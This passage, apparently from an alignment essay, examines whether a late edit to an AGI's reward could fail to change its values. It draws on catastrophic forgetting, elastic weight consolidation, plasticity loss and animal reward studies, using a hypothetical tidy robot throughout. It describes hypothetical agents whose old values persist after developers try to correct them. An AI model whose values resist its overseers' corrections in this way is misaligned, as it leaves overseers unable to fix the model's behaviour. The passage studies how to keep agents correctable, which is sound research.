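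Grossberg thought that the end of a critical period raises the same dilemma. He cites experiments by Kasamatsu and Pettigrew, who prevented normal plasticity in kittens' visual cortex by using a poison to deplete its noradrenaline, a chemical linked to arousal. They also restored plasticity after the critical period by adding noradrenaline. If closure is one of the brain's answers to the dilemma, and machines face the same dilemma, developers might adopt closure too. This is the best argument for the pressure route to P2, the premise that the cause of closure applies to learners in general.

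### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, and each parameter usually contributes to many different answers. Suppose the tidy robot estimates an evening's reward by adding one number for a clear carpet and another for a clear table. On its first evenings both were clear and the reward was 1, so it settled on 0.5 for each. For the next week, only the carpet is clear and the reward is 0. Training lowers the carpet's number to 0 but leaves the table's at 0.5, because the table's number isn't used in these estimates. The robot now expects only 0.5 from an evening with both surfaces clear, although every such evening so far has earned 1. Setting the carpet's number to 0 and the table's to 1 would have fitted all the evenings, but training on the new ones alone would not raise the table's number.

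When the loss is sudden and severe, researchers call it *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it by training a network on simple addition. The network first learned the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, then began on those that include a 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

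People usually forget more gradually than the network does. Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs such as "dax" and "regal", then learn a new adjective for each nonsense syllable. The volunteers forgot the first pairs slowly. Rats sometimes behave more like the network. In experiments that French reviews, rats learned that food arrived after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had kept nothing of the original lesson. Rats that had first learned both durations together could later switch between them rapidly.

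Forgetting can also look more complete than it is. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network that no longer got any of its old answers right could often relearn them very quickly, so some trace must have remained in the parameters. Later researchers found cases where little or nothing remained.

In an ordinary network, new training tends to overwrite earlier learning unless something protects it, which is nearly the opposite of what P2 predicts. Lock-in becomes a risk when developers add that protection. Some networks also learn less readily after long training, but that is a separate problem.

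### What protection does to a later edit

The simplest protection against forgetting is a lower learning rate, which also slows new learning. If the robot moved its estimate 0.5% of the way towards each evening's result instead of 5%, the edit would still work, but the estimate would take about 140 evenings rather than 14 to get halfway to a new level of reward.

A penalty on moving parameters can have a more lasting effect. The best-known method of this kind is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After a network has learned task A, the method estimates how much each parameter matters to that task. While the network learns task B, it minimises

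L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a parameter and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the parameters near their old values, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

The effect on a late edit is easiest to see with a single parameter w. Suppose its best value was 0 under the old rule and is 1 under the new one. With a spring of stiffness k, training minimises

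½(w − 1)² + ½k·w²

The minimum is where (w − 1) + k·w = 0, so w = 1/(1 + k). Without a spring, the parameter moves to 1. With k = 1 it stops halfway, and with k = 9 it moves a tenth of the way. More training won't move it further, because it has already reached the minimum. In this case, protecting old learning is a cause of lock-in.

The method is meant to avoid this by using parameters that the old task doesn't need. Suppose a new skill requires w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the old task depends heavily on w₁ (k = 9) but hardly at all on w₂ (k = 0.1). Training ends with w₁ = 0.01 and w₂ = 0.9, which gets the network 91% of the way to the new skill and barely disturbs the old one.

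A reward edit may not allow such a workaround, because it can require the robot to score a familiar outcome differently. Suppose the robot's score for clearing the carpet is w₁ + w₂. Both parameters contributed to the old score, so both have stiff springs. With k = 9 for each spring, the sum moves only 2/11 (18%) of the way to its new value.

The experiments on EWC have mostly tested the easier case. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With no penalty, the network forgot earlier tasks. With the same penalty on every parameter, it remembered the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. With EWC, it remembered earlier tasks and learned new ones. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari video games. Reaching human level on a game scored 1, so the maximum total was 10. Ordinary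 training never got the total above 1, whereas agents with EWC learned several games. A 2025 paper by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, replicated the benefit on digit tasks and found that EWC slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. In none of these experiments did a later task reverse what the network should do in an earlier one.

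Programmers who wanted to reverse something the robot had learned could set λ to zero while it learned the new rule, though this would also leave everything else the springs were protecting open to change. Or they could repeatedly reattach the springs at the parameter's current value. With k = 9, each round would close a tenth of the remaining gap, so passing halfway would take seven rounds. The lock-in lasts only as long as the programmers leave the penalty unchanged.

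### Replay and the brain's two memory systems

*Replay* means storing old examples and mixing them with new ones during training. If the robot had trained again on examples from its early evenings during the week when only the carpet was clear, training would have found the solution of 0 for the carpet and 1 for the table. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the amount of stored material grows with each task.

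Replay lets a network learn from both old and new examples when they agree, but acts like the spring when they conflict. With k old examples for each new one, minimising the average squared error again gives w = 1/(1 + k). Stored evenings that still carry rewards from the old rule would therefore hold the old value in place until the programmers removed or corrected them.

Mammals may use a form of replay as well. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed *complementary learning systems* theory, in which the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and extracts general patterns. Parisi, Kemker and colleagues (2018) review the theory in *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* and note that brain areas learn at different speeds. An animal with two such systems can act on new information immediately without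 overwriting older knowledge. If an AGI had them too, its behaviour might change soon after programmers edited its reward, while the slower system still held the old values.

The neocortex also seems to protect particular connections, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) was designed to imitate this. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its dendritic spines grow and stay large for months, even while it learns other things. If experimenters selectively erase those spines, the mouse loses the skill.

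Not every part of the brain should protect what it has learned, though. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (2013), Grossberg argues that people need to keep recognising old friends after meeting new ones, but that controlling an adult's arm with the settings learned in infancy would be harmful. For spatial and motor learning, he calls catastrophic forgetting "a good property". The distinction may be less sharp than he suggests, since *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that people overwrite an earlier motor skill under some conditions and keep it under others. Still, if different parts of the brain need different balances of stability and plasticity, that gives little support to the idea that all learning must eventually stop.

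### How well current language models keep old skills

Recent experiments with language models show both overwriting and overprotection. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter model 100 skills for combining software tools, divided into five groups taught one after another. When training moved from the second group to the third, the model's success rate on the second fell from around 80% to zero within ten steps with each of the three training methods they used.

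Much of the old learning was still there. One version of the model failed all 408 test requests from the second group, but when Qiu and colleagues gave it the name of the skill each request needed, it completed 69.85% of them correctly. The original model, which had never learned the skills, completed none even with the same names. With further training on the third group, naming the skill helped less, and under one of the methods it eventually stopped helping.

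Their remedy was to train a small set of extra parameters for each group and then freeze it. A separate router, which kept learning as new groups arrived, chose which set should handle each request. The system averaged 66% success across all five groups, within two percentage points of replay, without storing old examples. A similar design would let programmers add new values without overwriting the old ones, so the old ones could come back. The router sent about one request in fifteen to the wrong set. That error rate would be tolerable if it meant occasionally forgetting a skill, but possibly dangerous if it brought back a value that the programmers thought they had replaced.

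How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. When the two methods performed equally well on a new task, reinforcement learning did much less damage to the model's other abilities. They attribute this to reinforcement learning training the model on its own answers, which tends to keep it close to its old behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting.

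Shenfeld and colleagues also propose that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from its old ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate relationship of this kind on one dataset and often the reverse on another, though each comparison included only six data points. The more modest finding, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, would help a late reward edit because the agent should keep most of its knowledge. But it might also keep any old habit that the new rule doesn't penalise.

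In the most relevant test, models had to change old answers. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating models of the same size, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. One method trained the model to stay close to its own previous answers. It had been among the best at accumulating unrelated skills, but it struggled to learn the changed facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls the failure to update "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning did better, although its average gain on the changed facts was only 1.6 percentage points. No method was best in every test, and the ranking might differ in larger models.

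These experiments concern skills and facts, so they don't show how values would respond. They do show that a method that preserves old skills well can be bad at revising old answers. Developers who chose it to preserve skills could therefore make late edits harder without intending to.

### Protecting knowledge without protecting values

An AGI that forgot arithmetic whenever it learned geography would be useless, so its developers would have a strong reason to protect its knowledge. They would have less reason to protect its values from a reward edit, since the edit would be meant to change those values. Whether they can protect the knowledge and still change the values depends on how the machine stores the two.

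In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI in which separate algorithms train the world-model and the value function. Protecting only the knowledge would be fairly easy in this AGI. If the world-model and the value function are stored in separate parameters, programmers could keep the springs on the world-model and remove them from the value function.

Suppose the robot's world-model already represents whether a plan clears the carpet and whether it moves someone's belongings without asking. The value function could then be as simple as one number for each feature. Training under the old rule set these numbers to +1 and 0, and training under the new rule might set them to 0 and −1. This would change the two numbers without changing the robot's knowledge of the house.

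But the robot may not have represented the second feature, whose toy it is, because that didn't matter under the old rule. It would then have to learn a new distinction as well as a new preference, and strong protection of the world-model would hinder learning the distinction. Conversely, if the world-model keeps learning while the value function stays fixed, the concepts that the values refer to can change their meaning. Byrnes describes a motivation system built on these shifting concepts as resting on "shifting sand".

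The separation itself is also in doubt. Byrnes says that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, expects an AGI to have one large learned structure that contains both beliefs and desires. A commenter on the essay argues that people learn much of their morality from their culture through the world-model, and that these morals then spread to the value function. The commenter's example is utilitarianism, which hardly anyone felt drawn to before the 18th century but some people now feel viscerally. If so, the world-model might keep supplying moral ideas that counteract a change to the reward code.

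Value functions also hold some of an agent's skill. Byrnes grants that stopping an agent from updating its desires might somewhat reduce its abilities, because learned habits store the results of earlier planning. In a game-playing program, the value function contains the knowledge of which positions usually lead to a win, and that knowledge is a large part of playing well. Developers who wanted to preserve such skill would have a reason to protect at least some of the value function.

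The programmers might also want to protect values from one another. After Tuesday's edit, the robot should stop wanting to clear away the jigsaw but still want to avoid breaking mugs. If both preferences depend on the same parameters, retraining one could damage the other, just as the new sums damaged the old ones. This is the strongest reason to expect the dilemma to apply to values in particular. But the programmers need to protect only the values they want to keep, which they could do by replaying examples about mugs and leaving out the old examples about carpets.

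Kirkpatrick and colleagues' digit experiments give slight evidence about where in a network a reward edit would have to make changes. When tasks had very different images but the same ten labels, the network used separate parameters near the input and shared parameters near the output. A reward edit reverses this, since the robot sees the same carpet but needs to score it differently. Most of the necessary change might therefore be near the output, where it would disturb less of what the robot knows. This is a guess based on small networks that recognise digits, and nobody knows whether it would hold for an AGI.

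### A shared pressure with different solutions

Brains and artificial networks both face the stability–plasticity dilemma, as the pressure route to P2 requires. However, their solutions are less independent than the wings of birds, bats and insects. Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on synapses, and Parisi and colleagues describe a field that borrows from biology. If engineers copy the brain and get a similar solution, that is weak evidence that every learner would arrive at it.

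The solutions also differ in how much they resist a late edit. A spring can hold a value near its old setting indefinitely, a low learning rate only delays the change, and replay resists the change only if the stored examples contradict it. Separate parameters can leave the old value intact but unused. A developer who expects to edit the reward code can choose among these solutions, and can use different ones for the world-model and the value function. The pressure shared by brains and machines therefore supports a weaker version of P2, that a learner that protects its early learning will have some trouble revising it. It gives no reason to think the trouble must be permanent or must affect values.

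## Early-training effects in networks with no built-in closure

Artificial networks have no perineuronal nets, and new training tends to overwrite old learning unless developers protect it. Yet some networks never fully recover from poor early training. They are the best support for P2, because nobody built a critical period into them. It is less clear why they fail to recover, and whether an agent's values would behave the same way.

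### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a childhood cataract in neural networks trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained every network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the whole training set), however long the blur had lasted.

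A network could recover from a short initial period of training on blurred photographs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp ones. In a second experiment, the blur lasted 40 epochs but began at different points in training. It did the most damage around epoch 30, when a network trained without blur would have been improving fast, and little or none after accuracy had levelled off. Kittens show a similar pattern when experimenters close one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

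Achille and colleagues found much the same pattern, over a longer time scale, when they kept the learning rate fixed. Otherwise the obvious explanation would have been that the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that first saw sharp photographs at epoch 100 learned from them in steps about a twentieth as large as its first ones. They also found the pattern in other kinds of network and with handwritten digits.

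The researchers measured the network's Fisher information to see what had changed inside it. Changing a parameter by a small amount δ changes the network's predictions roughly in proportion to F·δ², where F is that parameter's Fisher information. Elastic weight consolidation uses the same quantity to set how strongly it resists changes to each parameter. The total across all parameters rose steeply early in training and then fell, although accuracy kept improving slowly. The network was most vulnerable to blur when the total was high.

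In networks that saw only sharp photographs, most of the information was in the middle layers. Blurring the photographs moved it towards the top layers, which respond to the overall look of an image. The information moved back to the middle layers if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the distribution stayed as it was and the network never learned to detect fine detail.

Achille and colleagues suggest that brains may lose physical connections because learning has already settled, not the other way round. That would be a strong form of P2. It fits poorly with the finding that the visual cortex of adult rats could change again after chondroitinase dissolved the perineuronal nets.

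Two other early disturbances, turning the photographs upside down and scrambling the labels, had no lasting effect. With scrambled labels, the network might have learned to call every cat a ship, but it recovered quickly once the correct labels returned. A late reward edit resembles the scrambled labels more than the blur, because it changes the right answer but not the input.

### Competition without a fall in plasticity

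Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause of critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse with equations. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Their networks had two pathways, like two eyes, and added the pathways' outputs together.

Suppose that each pathway has two layers and that there is one feature to learn. The strength of the first pathway is a = a₁a₂, the strength of the second is b = b₁b₂, and the two should add up to a target s. Training changes the first pathway according to

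da₁/dt = a₂(s − a − b)

da₂/dt = a₁(s − a − b)

and the second pathway in the same way. Both pathways learn from the same error, s − a − b. Each weight also grows in proportion to its partner, so a pathway that is ahead grows faster. Extra layers strengthen this advantage.

If s is 10 and nothing interferes, each pathway ends up at about 5 on average. If the experimenter stops the second pathway from learning at the start, the first grows to 10 by itself, and the error becomes 10 − 10 − 0 = 0. When the second pathway is free to learn again, it has no error to learn from and stays near zero. Stopping it late in training has no such effect, because both pathways have already reached about 5.

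The learning rate is constant throughout, and the neglected pathway can still learn. Kleinman and colleagues showed this by permanently removing one feature from the favoured pathway. Once the neglected pathway was free to learn, it picked up that feature and no others. R. W. Guillery found something similar in animals in 1972. After damage to part of the retina in the open eye, the eye that had been closed took over only the corresponding part of the view.

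*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides separate evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. An early experience can therefore have a permanent effect on a network that remains fully able to learn. This is the best support for the mathematics route to P2, but it is quite limited, because the network gave the same answers whichever pathway became dominant. The early experience had a lasting effect only on how the network produced those answers.

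Kleinman and colleagues tested whether early training affects a network's answers by training networks to fill in the hidden entries of a 100 × 100 table. The first table combined ten simple patterns, and the second combined five. When only 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible, long training on the first table made a network worse at completing the second, even after 30,000 more epochs. When 3,000 or 4,000 entries were visible, the harm disappeared. With few visible entries, the network could fit them all while keeping leftovers from the first table, so there was no error left for training to correct. More visible entries made the leftovers produce errors that training could correct.

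If value functions behave similarly, old values should survive a late edit mainly where the new rewards don't contradict them. Suppose the tidy robot loses reward for boxing up the jigsaw in the living room, and never enters the daughter's bedroom in the weeks after the edit. It could learn to leave the living room alone and still assign value to clearing her floor. Its programmers would need to train it in more varied situations rather than make it more plastic.

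### Loss of plasticity

Networks can also become worse at learning in general. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

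Networks trained on a series of tasks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early ones. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and some did worse. Another network learned 100 categories of photograph, five at a time, while still training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to do worse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

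Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for moving forwards efficiently. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the robot adapted less and less well. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it could no longer walk and failed in every episode. So an agent that loses plasticity can also lose what it learned first, instead of having it locked in.

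Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning that they hardly responded to anything. Others had become redundant, and the weights had often grown large. Penalizing large weights helped, as did combining that penalty with small random changes. The best repair was *continual backpropagation*, which replaces a few of the least-used units with fresh random ones during training. In the experiment with 100 categories, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and Dohare and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not intrinsic to deep learning". Some popular techniques made the loss worse, so engineers could cause it by accident.

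Later work has extended the finding to language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) at each turn. After every full rotation, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The first rotations usually helped the larger models, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The turn at which this decline began roughly followed

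T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling P therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 turns, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 314 million.

The decline was small enough that differences between the languages often obscured it. It also appeared in models that learned all eight languages at once, so it does not require abrupt changes of task. Dormant units and large weights were common, but neither consistently predicted which models would decline, or when. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most repairs for reinforcement-learning agents work without explaining why the agents lost plasticity.

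Abrupt changes may still worsen the loss of plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is less severe when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next can reduce it. Programmers could try editing a reward the same way, moving from the old rule to the new one over several weeks, although the robot would still receive some reward for the wrong thing in the meantime.

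### The primacy bias

Reinforcement-learning agents collect their own experience, so a bad start can reinforce itself. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and then updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone. They then trained it normally, but it still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

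Training an agent this way is unrealistic, but milder versions also caused problems. An agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to a new copy with random parameters, which soon learned to run well. This showed that the first agent had collected good enough experience but could no longer learn from it.

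The researchers addressed this by periodically resetting some or all of the agent's networks while keeping its stored experience. They reset only the last of five layers in an agent for Atari games, but reset every network completely in one for simulated robots. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps.

| Agent and tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
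|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robot control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

Each score is an average over the middle half of the results. The resets helped most when agents made many updates from each piece of experience. Deleting the stored experience as well was highly damaging, so the agents needed to discard what they had learned from their early experience while keeping the record of it.

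The effect of a late reward edit depends on which part of an agent has lost plasticity. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that, in the SAC algorithm, preserving plasticity matters more in the critic, the network that learns the value function, than in the network that chooses actions. It also cites a finding that networks lose plasticity especially badly when the numbers they must predict are all far from zero. A new reward rule with a very different scale might therefore reduce plasticity in the critic, the part of the agent it is meant to change.

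### Second languages

People generally learn a second language less well if they start after childhood, but adults who move abroad rarely forget their first. Children can forget their first language completely. Some adults born in Korea and adopted by French families as children no longer recognised Korean, although they had lived there for up to eight years. Some researchers attribute these age effects to the maturing brain, and others say that learning one language well makes it harder for any learner to learn another.

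*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested the second explanation with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models of about 130 million parameters. Some copies learned German or Finnish for six epochs and then English for six. Others alternated between English and the other language from the start. The late starters did as well in English as the early starters, or slightly better, whereas people do better when they start early.

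The models that switched languages also forgot most of their first one, even when training was extended to 48 epochs per language. Human-like effects appeared only when Constantinescu and colleagues used elastic weight consolidation to reduce the models' plasticity before English began. The models then kept more of the first language and learned English less well. Extra training did not overcome this limit on their English, as one would expect if elastic weight consolidation were holding the parameters in place.

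This result refutes the claim that every successful learner develops a critical period, if the models count as successful. The models chose the grammatical sentence in 75% of test pairs, compared with 89% for people. Older experiments on tiny networks found that early learning became entrenched, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that larger models may have enough spare capacity to avoid this. They raised the learning rate again when training on English began, as engineers normally do when they train a finished model on something new, and this may have helped to prevent a critical period.

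Blur may have caused permanent damage when German did not because coarse features are enough to classify many sharp photographs correctly and the network can memorise the rest, leaving little error to drive it to learn better features. A model that knows only German makes large errors in English, so it keeps learning. This would also explain the results for the scrambled labels, which were plainly wrong once the correct ones returned, and for the tables with more visible entries. It doesn't explain the result for the four-legged robot, which should have been making large errors for most of its million steps. The language models also did not suffer a general loss of plasticity, perhaps because they changed tasks only once. Dohare and colleagues' results suggest that such losses may not appear after a small number of changes.

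### Falling learning rates

Scott Alexander compares childhood to a falling learning rate in *More Thoughts On Critical Windows*, and such a rate can cause real closure. Suppose the tidy robot starts by moving its value estimate 5% of the way towards each evening's reward, and this step shrinks by 3% every evening, as the learning rate did per epoch in the main blur experiment. By evening 100 the step is about 0.24%. If the programmers edit the reward then and leave the schedule alone, the estimate will never move more than about 8% of the way to the new reward. They can remove this kind of closure by changing one number, the step size. If they restart the schedule at 5%, the estimate will get about 82% of the way, and if they hold the step at 5%, it can go all the way.

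The learning-rate schedule does not explain all of these effects. The blurred-image effect and the competition between pathways both appeared at a constant learning rate. In the experiment with 100 categories, Dohare and colleagues raised the rate from 0.0008 back to 0.1 for each new group of five, yet the network still fell behind. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues restarted their schedule for each language and also cleared the optimiser's record of past corrections, but their models still declined. Raising the learning rate undoes the effect of having lowered it, but may not undo the changes that long training has made to the parameters.

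### Poor data and changed rewards

These experiments make P2 more plausible than the bird studies do, at least in its weaker form, that some learners show lasting early effects without built-in closure. Constantinescu and colleagues' models count against the stronger form, that all learners do. P3 is harder to assess, because the experiments changed almost everything except the goal the network was trained toward.

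| Experiment | What changed during training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues | Sharpness of the photographs, or their labels | Accuracy |
| Kleinman and colleagues | Which pathway could learn, or which table to complete | Share of each pathway, or error on hidden entries |
| Dohare and colleagues | Categories of photograph, or friction of the floor | Accuracy, or reward earned |
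| Nikishin and colleagues | Number of updates on early experience | Reward earned |
| Constantinescu and colleagues | Language | Prediction and grammar |

An agent may earn little reward because it is competently pursuing something else or because it is incompetent, as the collapsed ant was. A network that cannot detect fine detail has a representation problem, which could limit the distinctions a new reward rule can rely on but would not make the network prefer the old rule. Even the scrambled labels, the closest thing here to a changed reward, were facts for the network to predict. The network in that experiment did not act on a preference and could not avoid training that would have changed one.

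Nikishin and colleagues came closest to testing P3, because some of their agents had value functions that failed to follow the reward. In one run, the agent's estimates of future reward had become far too high and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. Another agent reached its goal in about 2% of attempts, but its value function learned nothing useful from those successes. This happens in part because a value function learns partly from its own predictions, so its errors can sustain themselves. If this happened to an AGI after a late reward edit, its learned values would not follow the new code.

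However, both agents were stuck with values that had never worked, and they earned almost no reward. P3 requires an agent that has learned good values under one rule and cannot learn different ones under another. Resets also repaired both failures. The equivalent for the tidy robot would be to erase some or all of its value function, rescore a year of stored evenings under the new rule, and retrain it on them. The programmers would need records of which moves the family had requested, and would have to keep the robot away from the jigsaw until it had relearned.

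## Late changes to reward in adult animals and people

The last of the four premises, P4, is that a late reward edit is relevantly like experience that arrives after a critical period closes. Imprinting experiments change only an animal's experience, so testing P4 requires adults whose inborn rewards change. Puberty, pregnancy and some medicines cause such changes.

A rat's liking for salt can change through late experience or through a late change to reward. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that experience can do this in adult rats. One day of drinking salt water changed their later preference for salt, whereas a day of dehydration or salty food did not. The reward itself changes when a rat runs short of sodium. Salt tastes as salty as before, but the rat now likes it.

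A late change to reward can have three different results. Suppose a man who has always thought gambling stupid starts taking a medicine and feels drawn to casinos. His *wanting* has changed, at least while the medicine acts. If casinos still attract him months after he stops taking it, his *learned values* have changed too. What he *endorses* on reflection has changed only if he now thinks gambling is a good way to spend an evening, and he could gamble while still thinking it stupid.

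### A sudden taste for salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Robinson and Berridge taught 12 rats to avoid a metal lever. Each time the lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered water three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

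Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe shortage of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were as interested in the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. None of them had tasted strong salt water in the new state, so they had never directly experienced enjoying it.

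The attraction depended on the shortage. Once the rats' sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) reported a similar reversal with places. Their rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. Later, with no drinks present, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the plain-water one. When the researchers swapped the two groups' sodium levels, the preferences swapped too.

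In both experiments, what the rats wanted changed with the state of their bodies, though what they had learned, such as which lever came before salt, may not have changed. Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that an inborn circuit began to treat the expectation of salt as good. He also considers a more ordinary explanation, that the rats may have been slightly short of sodium at some point, eaten something faintly salty and learned from that.

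If Byrnes's main explanation is right, the injections changed an input to the rats' reward rule, not the rule itself, which had always been something like "salt is good when sodium is low". Similarly, if the tidy robot's original code had doubled the reward for a clear carpet whenever guests were due, the robot's reward could change without anyone editing the code.

Salt appetite may also bypass some of the brain mechanisms usually associated with reward. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when an animal is short of sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. Salt may therefore be a poor guide to how a value function responds to other changes in reward.

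### Rewards that rats had to taste first

Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which a change of bodily state had no such immediate effect. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had been given both sugar water and pellets while thirsty before the training, strongly preferred the lever. Apparently a rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then.

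Even within a single routine, one part could change while another did not. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats learned while hungry to press a lever and then open a flap to reach food. When he tested them on a full stomach, they still pressed the lever often but did not open the flap. Rats trained on a full stomach and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Byrnes thinks inborn reactions respond mainly to what is about to happen, so they affect the last step of a plan more than the first.

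Salt-deprived rats behaved similarly when they had to work for salt. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water for some rats and a door to plain water for others. The other door occasionally opened by itself, so both groups tasted salt equally often. When the researchers made the rats short of sodium and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. The shortage seems to have made the rats generally more active without raising the value of the action that had produced salt.

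Long practice can make behaviour even more resistant to late changes in reward. Rats that have pressed a lever often enough may keep pressing it after they no longer want the reward it delivers. This initial failure to respond doesn't show that the animal can no longer learn, though it resembles lock-in. The thirsty rats showed that an action's value can change once the animal has experienced the reward in its new state.

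If an AGI also combined inborn reactions with learned values, a reward edit could have equally uneven effects. The tidy robot might keep fetching the box for the jigsaw, then stop just before picking up the pieces. Testing only one step would mislead the programmers, since the edit would seem to have failed at the first step and worked at the last.

### Puberty

Puberty adds sexual reward after a person has already developed a detailed world-model and many preferences. A ten-year-old may know a fair amount about kissing and find it revolting, but find it much more appealing five years later. Byrnes compares the inborn rule to a line of code that increases sex drive when an animal becomes fertile. He thinks the idea of mating could then attract an animal that has never mated, just as the lever attracted rats that had never enjoyed strong salt water.

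The new sexual desire usually lasts for decades, and through it people learn to value particular partners, places and songs. Most people endorse the desire, but some don't. A monk, for example, may feel it all his life and consistently want to be rid of it.

Puberty adds to earlier values more than it replaces them. A teenager who falls in love, for example, can still care about football and her grandmother. Earlier learning may also influence what the new drive is directed at, as in zebra finches, which learn whom to court before they mature. If a reward edit worked like this, an AGI might gain the new value its programmers intended but keep the old one they wanted to remove.

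Puberty is hard to interpret as evidence about late edits, though, because adolescents' brains are still developing and other people start treating them differently at about the same time. It would be difficult to separate the effects of a new reward from those of high plasticity or new experience.

### The onset of parenting

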